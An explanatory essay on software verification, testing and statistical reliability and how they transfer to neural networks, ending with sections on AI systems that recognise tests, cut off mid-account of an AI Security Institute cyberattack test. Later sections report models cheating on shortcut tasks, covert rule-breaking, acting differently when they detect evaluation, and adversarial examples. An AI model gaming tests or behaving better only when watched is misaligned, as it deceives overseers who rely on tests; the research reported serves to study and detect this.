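# Verification, testing and formal design: what works for conventional software and what carries over to learned AI systems

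## How checking a program differs from checking a trained network

Software verification is the branch of computer science concerned with showing that a program does what its makers intended. Engineers do this by running the program and examining the results, searching through the states it can reach, proving theorems about it, and inspecting the finished code. Sometimes they derive a design from theory before writing any code. They developed these methods for conventional software, whose instructions a person, or now often an AI, wrote to meet a stated purpose. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from parameters that an automatic procedure has fitted to data. The best-known example is the neural network, which underlies today's language models and image recognisers. Whether the older methods work on neural networks depends on what each method requires of the system being checked.

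### Checking a sorting routine

A sorting routine takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Before anyone can check it, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For sorting, the specification has two main parts: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as many times as before. Without the second part, which is easy to forget, a routine that returned only zeros would pass. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, uses eight lines to specify a fast Java sorting routine of about 900 lines.

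Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. For a sorting program, a tester might enter 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Each test covers one input, and a list of ten 32-bit integers can take about 10^96 different values, so testers can try only a small sample of them.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. To cover them all, the proof uses symbols in place of particular numbers. Insertion sort, for example, takes the elements of a list one at a time and inserts each into its place among those before it. After the first round, the first element is trivially in order. If the first k elements are in order after k rounds, inserting the next one leaves the first k + 1 in order. So after the last round the whole list is in order, however long it is. Programmers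 call a statement that holds after every round of a loop an invariant, and finding the right one takes much of the effort in a proof.

TimSort, the standard Java routine for sorting objects, shows what can happen when a program relies on an invariant that nobody has checked. It divides the list into sorted stretches and keeps their lengths on a stack, where each length is supposed to exceed the sum of the next two. The programmers used this invariant to calculate how large the stack had to be. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the routine correct and found that the invariant can fail. With lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the code merges 25 and 20, checks only the top of the stack, and stops at 120, 80, 45, 30, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. For a list of 67,108,864 elements, the worst case needs 41 places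 on the stack, but the code reserved only 40, so the program crashed. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to include such an input. CWI, the Dutch institute where de Gouw worked, notes that people had known of the bug since 2013 and that an earlier fix had not cured it.

The team then repaired the code and proved that it always finishes without throwing an exception. They did not prove that it sorts, and a proof establishes only what its specification covers. Beckert and colleagues proved that their routine sorts. The proof took about four person-months and a million steps, 4,000 of them done by hand. The work also exposed a bug that could make the original version of the routine run forever on a list that repeated one value many times.

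A verifier is a program that checks whether another program or a network has a given property. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it can decide every property it accepts as input. A verifier that always returned "don't know" would be sound but useless. For networks, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Testing meets this added requirement, since a failed test is a real counterexample, but passing a thousand tests doesn't show that the property holds for untested inputs.

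### How a network computes, and where its weights come from

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Every unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three ReLU units that can be written on one line:

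output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds whatever x₁ has in excess of it. The network therefore computes the larger of its two inputs, and anyone can see why. Bollig sets beside it a network of the same shape with different weights:

output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79 for the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), so a tester with those results would probably conclude that it, too, picks the larger number, with a small error. But it returns 107.9 for (100, 0) and 0.07 for (−5, −3). The formula is precise, but a reader can't tell from it what the network is for, even though it contains only ten numbers. A large language model contains many billions.

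Training sets those numbers automatically, usually starting from random weights. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. They choose the examples, the measure of error and the shape of the network, but not the individual weights. The procedure often works very well, but, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, it doesn't formally guarantee that the resulting behaviour is correct.

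### What a verifier loses

The first thing lost in moving from programs to trained networks is the specification. For a network that labels animals in photographs, a full specification would have to define, pixel by pixel, which images show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. A hand-written dog recogniser would have the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the task, but people use training mostly for tasks of this kind. Labelled examples serve as a substitute for the specification, but they define the right answer only for the images they include.

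Partial specifications are still possible. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives their general form: for every input that meets one condition, the network's output meets another. A specification can require that a slight change to a photograph not change its label, or that a loan decision not depend on the applicant's gender. The specification of a sorting routine has the same form, but these partial specifications cover only a small part of what users want from the system.

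A trained network also differs from a program in that nobody assigned jobs to its parts. The Java sorter consists of methods, each with a job. Beckert and colleagues wrote down what each method had to achieve, proved the methods correct separately and combined the results. The units inside a network have only weights, though researchers may discover after training what some of them do. According to Logical Hacking, a site on formal methods and security, this is a problem for industrial certification because the standards call for source code that an assessor can compare with a specification, and a neural network has no human-readable equivalent.

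Neural networks and conventional programs such as sorting routines both accept more inputs than anyone could list. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. The insertion-sort argument covers every possible list in a few sentences because the code treats every list in the same way. In a network, however, each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its sum along, different inputs produce different on-off patterns, and each pattern amounts to a separate formula. In general, no short argument is known that covers all the patterns together.

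Earlier results are also harder to reuse after a network changes than after a program does. The repair to TimSort altered one method. When Android's programmers fixed the same bug differently, de Gouw and colleagues proved that version correct too, with only small changes to their specifications and proofs. Retraining a network typically changes all its weights at once. Earlier tests and proofs then describe a network that is no longer in use, and there is no unaltered module whose proof could be reused.

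### The argument of 2022

In 2022 rwallace, a pseudonymous writer who works in software, posted *Design, Implement and Verify* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post opposes calls to halt AI research, but its technical argument doesn't depend on that position. Programmers get reliable software, rwallace argues, by developing the design, the code and the verification together, so that they understand why the program works while they are building it. Since AI is software and no easier than other software, rwallace argues that approaches that fail elsewhere will fail for AI too. These include pure theory before anything exists, checking an inscrutable program after it is built, and producing the system by brute-force search. rwallace compares expecting theory alone to solve AI safety to expecting Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace, who worked on a mechanical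 computer in the nineteenth century, to foresee Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in modern processor chips.

"Brute-force search" here means a way of making the system, such as training one very large network on a lot of hardware, rather than the exhaustive searches engineers use to check finished designs. According to rwallace, either general AI is very hard and brute force will produce nothing amazing, or it is easier than that and the result will lack the safety properties people want. The first alternative now looks less plausible, since very large trained networks write software and prove theorems. The second remains a concern.

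The case against checking an AI after it is built starts from Rice's theorem. rwallace writes that, by this theorem, no program can correctly classify every possible AI as "friendly" or "not friendly".

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that any property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). Undecidable means that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always return the correct yes or no. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so a property of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, can still be easy to decide.

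A commenter on rwallace's post objected that this logic proves too much, because it applies equally to the property "adds two numbers", and people build calculators. The commenter supplied a program to make the point. Slightly rewritten, it runs as follows, where T is any program at all and a and b are whole numbers from zero up:

```
def complicated_add(a, b):
    machine = load(T)
    repeat a times:
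        machine.run_one_step()
    if machine.finished:
        return a + b - 1      # wrong
    return a + b              # right
```

If T runs forever, the answer is always right. If T finishes after two million steps, the answer is right for every a below two million and wrong from there on, so a tester who stopped at a million would see no fault. A perfect checker that could decide, for every program, whether it adds could also be used to learn whether any T ever finishes, by putting T into complicated_add and running the checker on it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs (the halting problem), so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for safety if the program takes a dangerous action instead of returning a wrong sum.

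Despite Rice's theorem, you can still write a program that returns a + b and prove it correct. Even for complicated_add, the proof is short if T is plainly an endless loop. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this argument in reply to an earlier paper that had used Rice's theorem against AI safety. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models but hold that engineers can still construct models that come with a proof of alignment.

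Gumbau Mezquita thinks this exception is narrow. A verifier may be able to check one fixed, finite system at one moment, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will still be safe after it next changes itself. That is true, but it too rules out only a method that works for every self-modifying system. Designers could still try to build a system whose changes they can check.

In the post, rwallace concedes that Rice's theorem, taken at face value, would forbid useful software, but answers that programmers never start from an arbitrary program. The dispute is therefore about whether a trained network is more like an arbitrary program or a calculator.

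### The other replies

Several commenters doubted that the three approaches fail even for ordinary software. Security researchers have analyzed much malware that was meant to be hard to understand, which is a form of after-the-fact checking. People wrote the first computer program entirely on paper, and brute-force search sometimes produces things that work. One commenter added that when people say a method "does not work", they often mean it is too expensive. A method that doubles programming time is a bad choice for an accounts system but a good one for a very powerful AI if it halves the chance of a catastrophe. These examples show that the approaches sometimes succeed, though malware is still code that a person wrote for a purpose, which the analyst tries to recover.

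Another reply proposes dropping completeness. No verifier can give a correct yes or no for every program, but one that may return "I don't know" can be sound, and the commenter expected it to return that only on contrived cases such as complicated_add. That is a reasonable hope for conventional software, since hardly anyone writes code that depends on whether some unrelated program finishes. For networks, whether this approach works depends on how often the verifier returns "I don't know" on the ones people use.

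The same commenter observed that big neural nets are not arbitrary programs and have plenty of structure to exploit. This is true of a plain ReLU network, which has no loops and so always finishes. Bollig shows how to translate the whole network into a finite formula of linear arithmetic, for which a complete decision procedure exists. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a network, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking is undecidable for a network inside a larger system that can run any program, but notes that such worst-case results leave open whether restricted systems can be checked.

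But the sorting proof depended on a different kind of structure. Beckert and colleagues guided their verifier with about 2,500 lines of annotation, written by people who knew what each method was for and why it worked. Nobody can write equivalent annotations for a trained network without first finding out what its parts do. This part of rwallace's argument does not depend on Rice's theorem.

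## Testing and statistical evidence

Testing requires much less knowledge of a system than proof does. A tester can run a trained network and look at its output without knowing what any of its weights does, and most of the evidence about today's networks comes from such tests. In 1969 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a software engineering conference that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

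An engineer needs a reason beyond a passed test to conclude anything about untested inputs. In conventional software, that reason often comes from the code. For example, a sorting routine that puts 3, 1, 2 in order will run the same instructions on 30, 10, 20. The reason can also come from statistics, if the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the program will receive in use.

### Test oracles and fuzzing

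Every test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an observed output is correct. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A general tool can serve as the oracle for the first kind by looking for violations in any program, but somebody has to supply the rules of the second kind.

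Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. It works best for failures that can be detected without specifying the correct output, such as crashes. A typical fuzzer starts from a few valid files, changes some bytes at random, runs the program, and records which code each file reached. It keeps the files that reached new code and changes those further. This lets it reach code deep inside a program without a description of the file format, and it can try thousands of inputs a second. By default it looks only for crashes and memory errors.

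Fuzzing results need checking whether or not the fuzzer reports crashes. According to FuzzingBrain, an AI-assisted fuzzing project, a fuzzer can produce 24,000 crashes overnight, almost none of them worth reporting. The project also audited 586 harnesses, the small programs that pass generated inputs to the code under test, from 70 open-source projects. It proposed 53 repairs and counts 45 of them as verified or merged. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two real bugs, so a long run without a crash may mean that the harness was not testing what it was meant to test.

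To find wrong answers as well as crashes, a fuzzer needs an oracle, which is something to check the program's output against. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a bug in a library that searches text for patterns. A search of "zabb" for "any character followed by abb, or else a single b" returned "b", although the whole of "zabb" matches and starts earlier. Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle. matklad recommends writing a second version of the algorithm, slow but simple enough to trust, and comparing the two on random inputs. matklad's own fuzzer found a different bug first and then this one, though matklad calls the argument weak because this bug was known in advance. Engineers can also build a proof on top of a fuzz test, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes.

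Often nobody has a second version. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break the implicit rules for how they should work, usually without causing a failure that automated tools detect. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four software libraries and gave the unrepaired code to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's AI models. In some trials they told the model which rule the code was breaking, and in others it had to work out the rule itself.

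| Method | Bugs found, rule not given | Bugs found, rule given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (running the code on symbols instead of numbers) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

For the first two methods, the model mainly lacked a statement of correct behaviour. Such a statement barely helped fuzzing, presumably because random changes seldom produce the particular input that triggers a logic bug. Newer models are better at inferring the correct behaviour. Without being told it, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by review, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one. The researchers had a perfect oracle because they could run each input through the old and the repaired code and compare the outputs, but this required someone to have already found and fixed the bugs.

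A trained network has no repaired version to compare its outputs with, so testers use labelled examples, human judges or another AI model as the oracle. Each of these is sometimes wrong.

### Structural coverage

Engineers who can't try every input can at least make sure that their tests run all the code. The weakest measure of this, statement coverage, is the share of instructions that at least one test has executed. Decision coverage also requires each yes-or-no decision to come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter and requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself.

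Suppose an aircraft allows reverse thrust if it is on the ground and either its wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | On ground | Wheels turning | Override | Reverse thrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | blocked |
| 3 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

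Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the third. Trying all combinations would take eight tests. With ten independent conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC can require as few as eleven.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, requires MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic. Engineers working to the standard first derive their tests from the requirements, then measure coverage. If some code never ran, they have either missed a test, failed to write down a requirement, or left in code that serves no requirement. Full coverage doesn't show that the code is right. Ordinary tests of TimSort, for example, run its faulty check many times, but with stretches of data that happen not to expose the fault.

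For a neural network, full coverage shows almost nothing. The code that runs a plain ReLU network amounts to this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = constant + sum of (weight × input)
        if total > 0: output = total
        else:         output = 0
```

In a network of any size, one photograph will make some totals positive and others negative, so a single test runs every line and takes both branches. That test even satisfies MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. Bollig's two small networks, only one of which picks the larger number, can run on identical code, so tests that cover the code for one network also cover it for the other. The networks differ in their weights, which the code reads in as data.

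Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. They counted a neuron as covered when at least one test pushed its output above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, a single random input covered 100% of the code but less than 10% of the neurons, so neuron coverage could at least distinguish a sparse test set from a thorough one. They then searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as an oracle, much like matklad's second algorithm, and exposed thousands of errors.

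It is doubtful that neuron coverage itself produced these results. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared test sets they had generated with higher and lower coverage. Raising coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

A plausible explanation is that a test must run a line of code to reveal a bug in it, whereas a network's error usually comes from many units acting together. Switching each unit on once tests few of the combinations. A hundred ReLU units have up to 2^100 on-off patterns, about 10^30, but two suitable inputs might be enough to cover all hundred units.

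### The rule of three

Statistics avoids the question of what is inside the system. Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test series in twenty would have no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

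Under the rule of three, showing that a system is very reliable takes an enormous number of trials. Regulators of civil aircraft want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing can't establish reliability at that level. DO-178C therefore specifies how engineers must develop and check their software, and doesn't require them to measure its failure rate.

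Language models raise the same difficulty because people use them so much. If a model answers a million test prompts without a harmful reply, its rate of harmful replies could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 harmful replies over a billion uses.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the method to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles an hour around the clock would need twelve and a half years.

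### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kalra and Paddock's test requires a record without deaths, whereas Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its percentages imply three such crashes, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had about 58. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths, too few for a comparison of deaths alone to show much.

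The evidence is strong for more common crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes in that distance, so we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's figures also work out to roughly 180 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a reduction of 82%.

The comparison depends on how the human crash rate is calculated. In Turnbull (2026), *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, a Waymo researcher says the team matched vehicle types, roads and cities. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. It did not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes its own cars look worse in the comparison.

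*Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports similar evidence from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, partly because the sample was small. Waymo's later data, which includes 21 million miles in Austin, puts the injury crash rate there 84% below the human rate. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but a figure based on few miles in one city can easily be misleading in either direction.

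All of this evidence concerns particular kinds of road. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. When Waymo began driverless freeway rides, its record on city streets could not be used to estimate their failure rate. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. Waymo says that nobody was hurt, but hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere had not tested the cars in freeway construction zones.

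Waymo changed its software many times over the period covered by the 271 million miles, which began in September 2020, so the totals combine results from a series of systems. Strictly applied, the rule of three requires restarting the count with each new version. Quartz reported a total of over 220 million miles in March 2026, which implies about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave a version unchanged for around sixteen months to cover 275 million miles.

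In practice, an update to driving software keeps much of the previous version, so the earlier driving record is still relevant. But applying that record to the new version requires knowing what changed, which can't be learned from the mileage. Waymo calls its driving data "retrospective validation" and judges whether its cars are ready by a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on other kinds of evidence.

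### Whether networks meet the conditions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are drawn from real use, the system stays unchanged, and nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail. The oracle must also detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

These conditions apply to conventional software too, but its testers can often do without them, because someone who has read the code can see which inputs it treats alike and try one from each group. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is harder with a language model. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four. The questions in a family have the same logic but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times and had another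 AI model grade the answers against a reference.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. A model passed a family of four questions only if it answered each one correctly on all four tries, and the same five models passed 86% of families on average. The gap is much wider further down the table, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single answers and 63% on families.

A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the near-copies in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. A tester who had tried only those three could reasonably have expected the models to do well on the fourth.

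Repeating a question provides much less evidence than asking a new one. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered correctly on all sixteen tries for only about 70% of families. The actual figure was 92%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. For such a model, a thousand runs of one prompt provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one independent trial than of a thousand.

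Human performance is also not much help in predicting which questions the models will get wrong. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved. People did worst at logic and arithmetic and best with pictures, while the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image.

These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it. This makes the exam far harder for models than a random sample of requests. A random sample also has drawbacks, because what people ask changes over time and dangerous requests may be as rare as one in millions.

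Networks also change often. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of the models in writing their exam, but by the time they ran it, Google had withdrawn that model and was sending its traffic to a successor. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the family score rose from 50% to 74%. A test of the earlier model would have predicted the later one's performance badly, and an update can just as easily make something worse.

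The condition about adversaries fails most dramatically. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 58% confidence. Training uses calculus to adjust a network's weights so that its error falls. They used the same calculus to adjust the photograph's pixels so that the error rose, and left the weights alone. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, too little for a person to see. The network then labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

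Random photographs essentially never contain such a pattern, so a network can score very well on a large and fair test set even though an attacker can make it fail at will. Conventional software has the same weakness in principle, but programmers could find and remove the cause of the TimSort crash. Training a network on adversarial examples makes it more resistant, but some still work, which is one reason researchers try to prove that small changes to an input can't alter the network's answer.

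Some recent work uses each test to estimate the probability of failure instead of only recording a pass or a fail. A language model chooses its words by probability, so a prompt that produced a safe answer may have had one chance in a million of producing a harmful one. Researchers can estimate that chance directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for each prompt in a sample and looked at how the highest chances grew as the sample grew. The growth followed a regular curve, which they extended to predict the highest chances among up to a thousand times as many prompts. The predictions held for several kinds of misbehaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry.

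In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models with inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. One of their methods samples more of the inputs that make a rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. It estimated the output's probability better than plain random sampling did.

Both approaches let testers infer considerably more from a limited number of tests than the rule of three does, but they still need the tested inputs to resemble the later ones. A forecast made from ordinary users' prompts is unreliable when someone is searching for the worst prompt, or when the model behaves differently if it detects a test.

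### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers faced a similar shortage of tests and developed coverage-driven verification, which tracks which situations have been tested rather than which code has run. Engineers first list the ways situations can vary. For a self-driving car, these might include the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. Each combination is a cell in a map, and the cell is empty until a test covers it. A program then generates random tests aimed at the empty cells, and automatic checkers judge the results. The method became standard for chips, and developers of self-driving cars now use it widely.

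One of the engineers who created the method argues that AI developers should adopt it. For a language model, the dimensions could be the kind of action requested, who requested it and how the model ought to respond. Developers already look for failures, retrain the model and test again. With a map, they can add a new dimension for each failure they find, which creates a whole group of new tests. Otherwise they might patch only the single case. The map also records the untested cells as a known risk.

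On this view, most of the misbehaviour people see in today's models resembles ordinary bugs, often caused by gaps in the specification. The engineer's example is a delivery robot that stood still and kept a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had specified that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe.

That example also shows the method's greatest weakness, since a map would have no cell for the wheelchair until someone thought of it. Chip designers can often justify treating the situations in one cell alike because they know how the circuit handles them, but this is harder to justify for a network. The families in *Humanity's First Exam* are smaller and more uniform than any practical cell, and models still failed one member while passing the other three. Such a map is good for finding failures and tracking what remains untested, but a filled cell is much weaker evidence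 for a network than for a chip.

The engineer bases the proposal on an analogy with chips and cars, and is much less confident that it can help with a model that strategically deceives its testers. When testers of a car stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is small or the testing has got stuck. With a very capable AI, another possible explanation is that the system has adapted to the tests.

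## Systems that can recognise a test

A test is evidence about later use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Engineers can usually assume this of conventional software, since a sorting routine works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen's engine software, however, distinguished emissions tests from ordinary driving, and for years it made the company's diesel cars look far cleaner than they were.

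### Volkswagen's test mode

In the official emissions test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory, and a driver followed a fixed, published schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, it ran the emission controls in full. At other times it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

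Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without examining any software. In a 2014 study for a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, they used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, and admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

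The road measurements had shown that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found the mechanism by reading the firmware, the program stored in the engine's control computer. The code tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared that distance at each moment with stored upper and lower limits. A car stays within these limits on an official test schedule but soon goes outside them in traffic. The researchers then wrote a program to search about 900 firmware versions for the same kind of code, and it found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

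A language model contains no such line of code. It can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and because test prompts often look different from real requests.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, than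 on chats.

That experiment asked the models directly. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, or examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. It could be picking up any difference in style between the two sets of prompts, which weakens the result as evidence that the models recognise tests.

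*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses for its recent models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

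### What recognition does to behaviour

Some experiments have found that models behave better when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The training was therefore probably less effective than it appeared.

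In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the added line on only one task and calls the result very tentative.

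Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers placed Gemini in scenarios that it recognised as artificial. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise.

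These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what a model infers about the test's purpose. It may act more carefully if it infers that someone is examining its conduct, but less carefully if it infers that nothing around it is real.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It sets them "capture the flag" challenges, in which they must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In July 2026 AISI gave the models real internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July.

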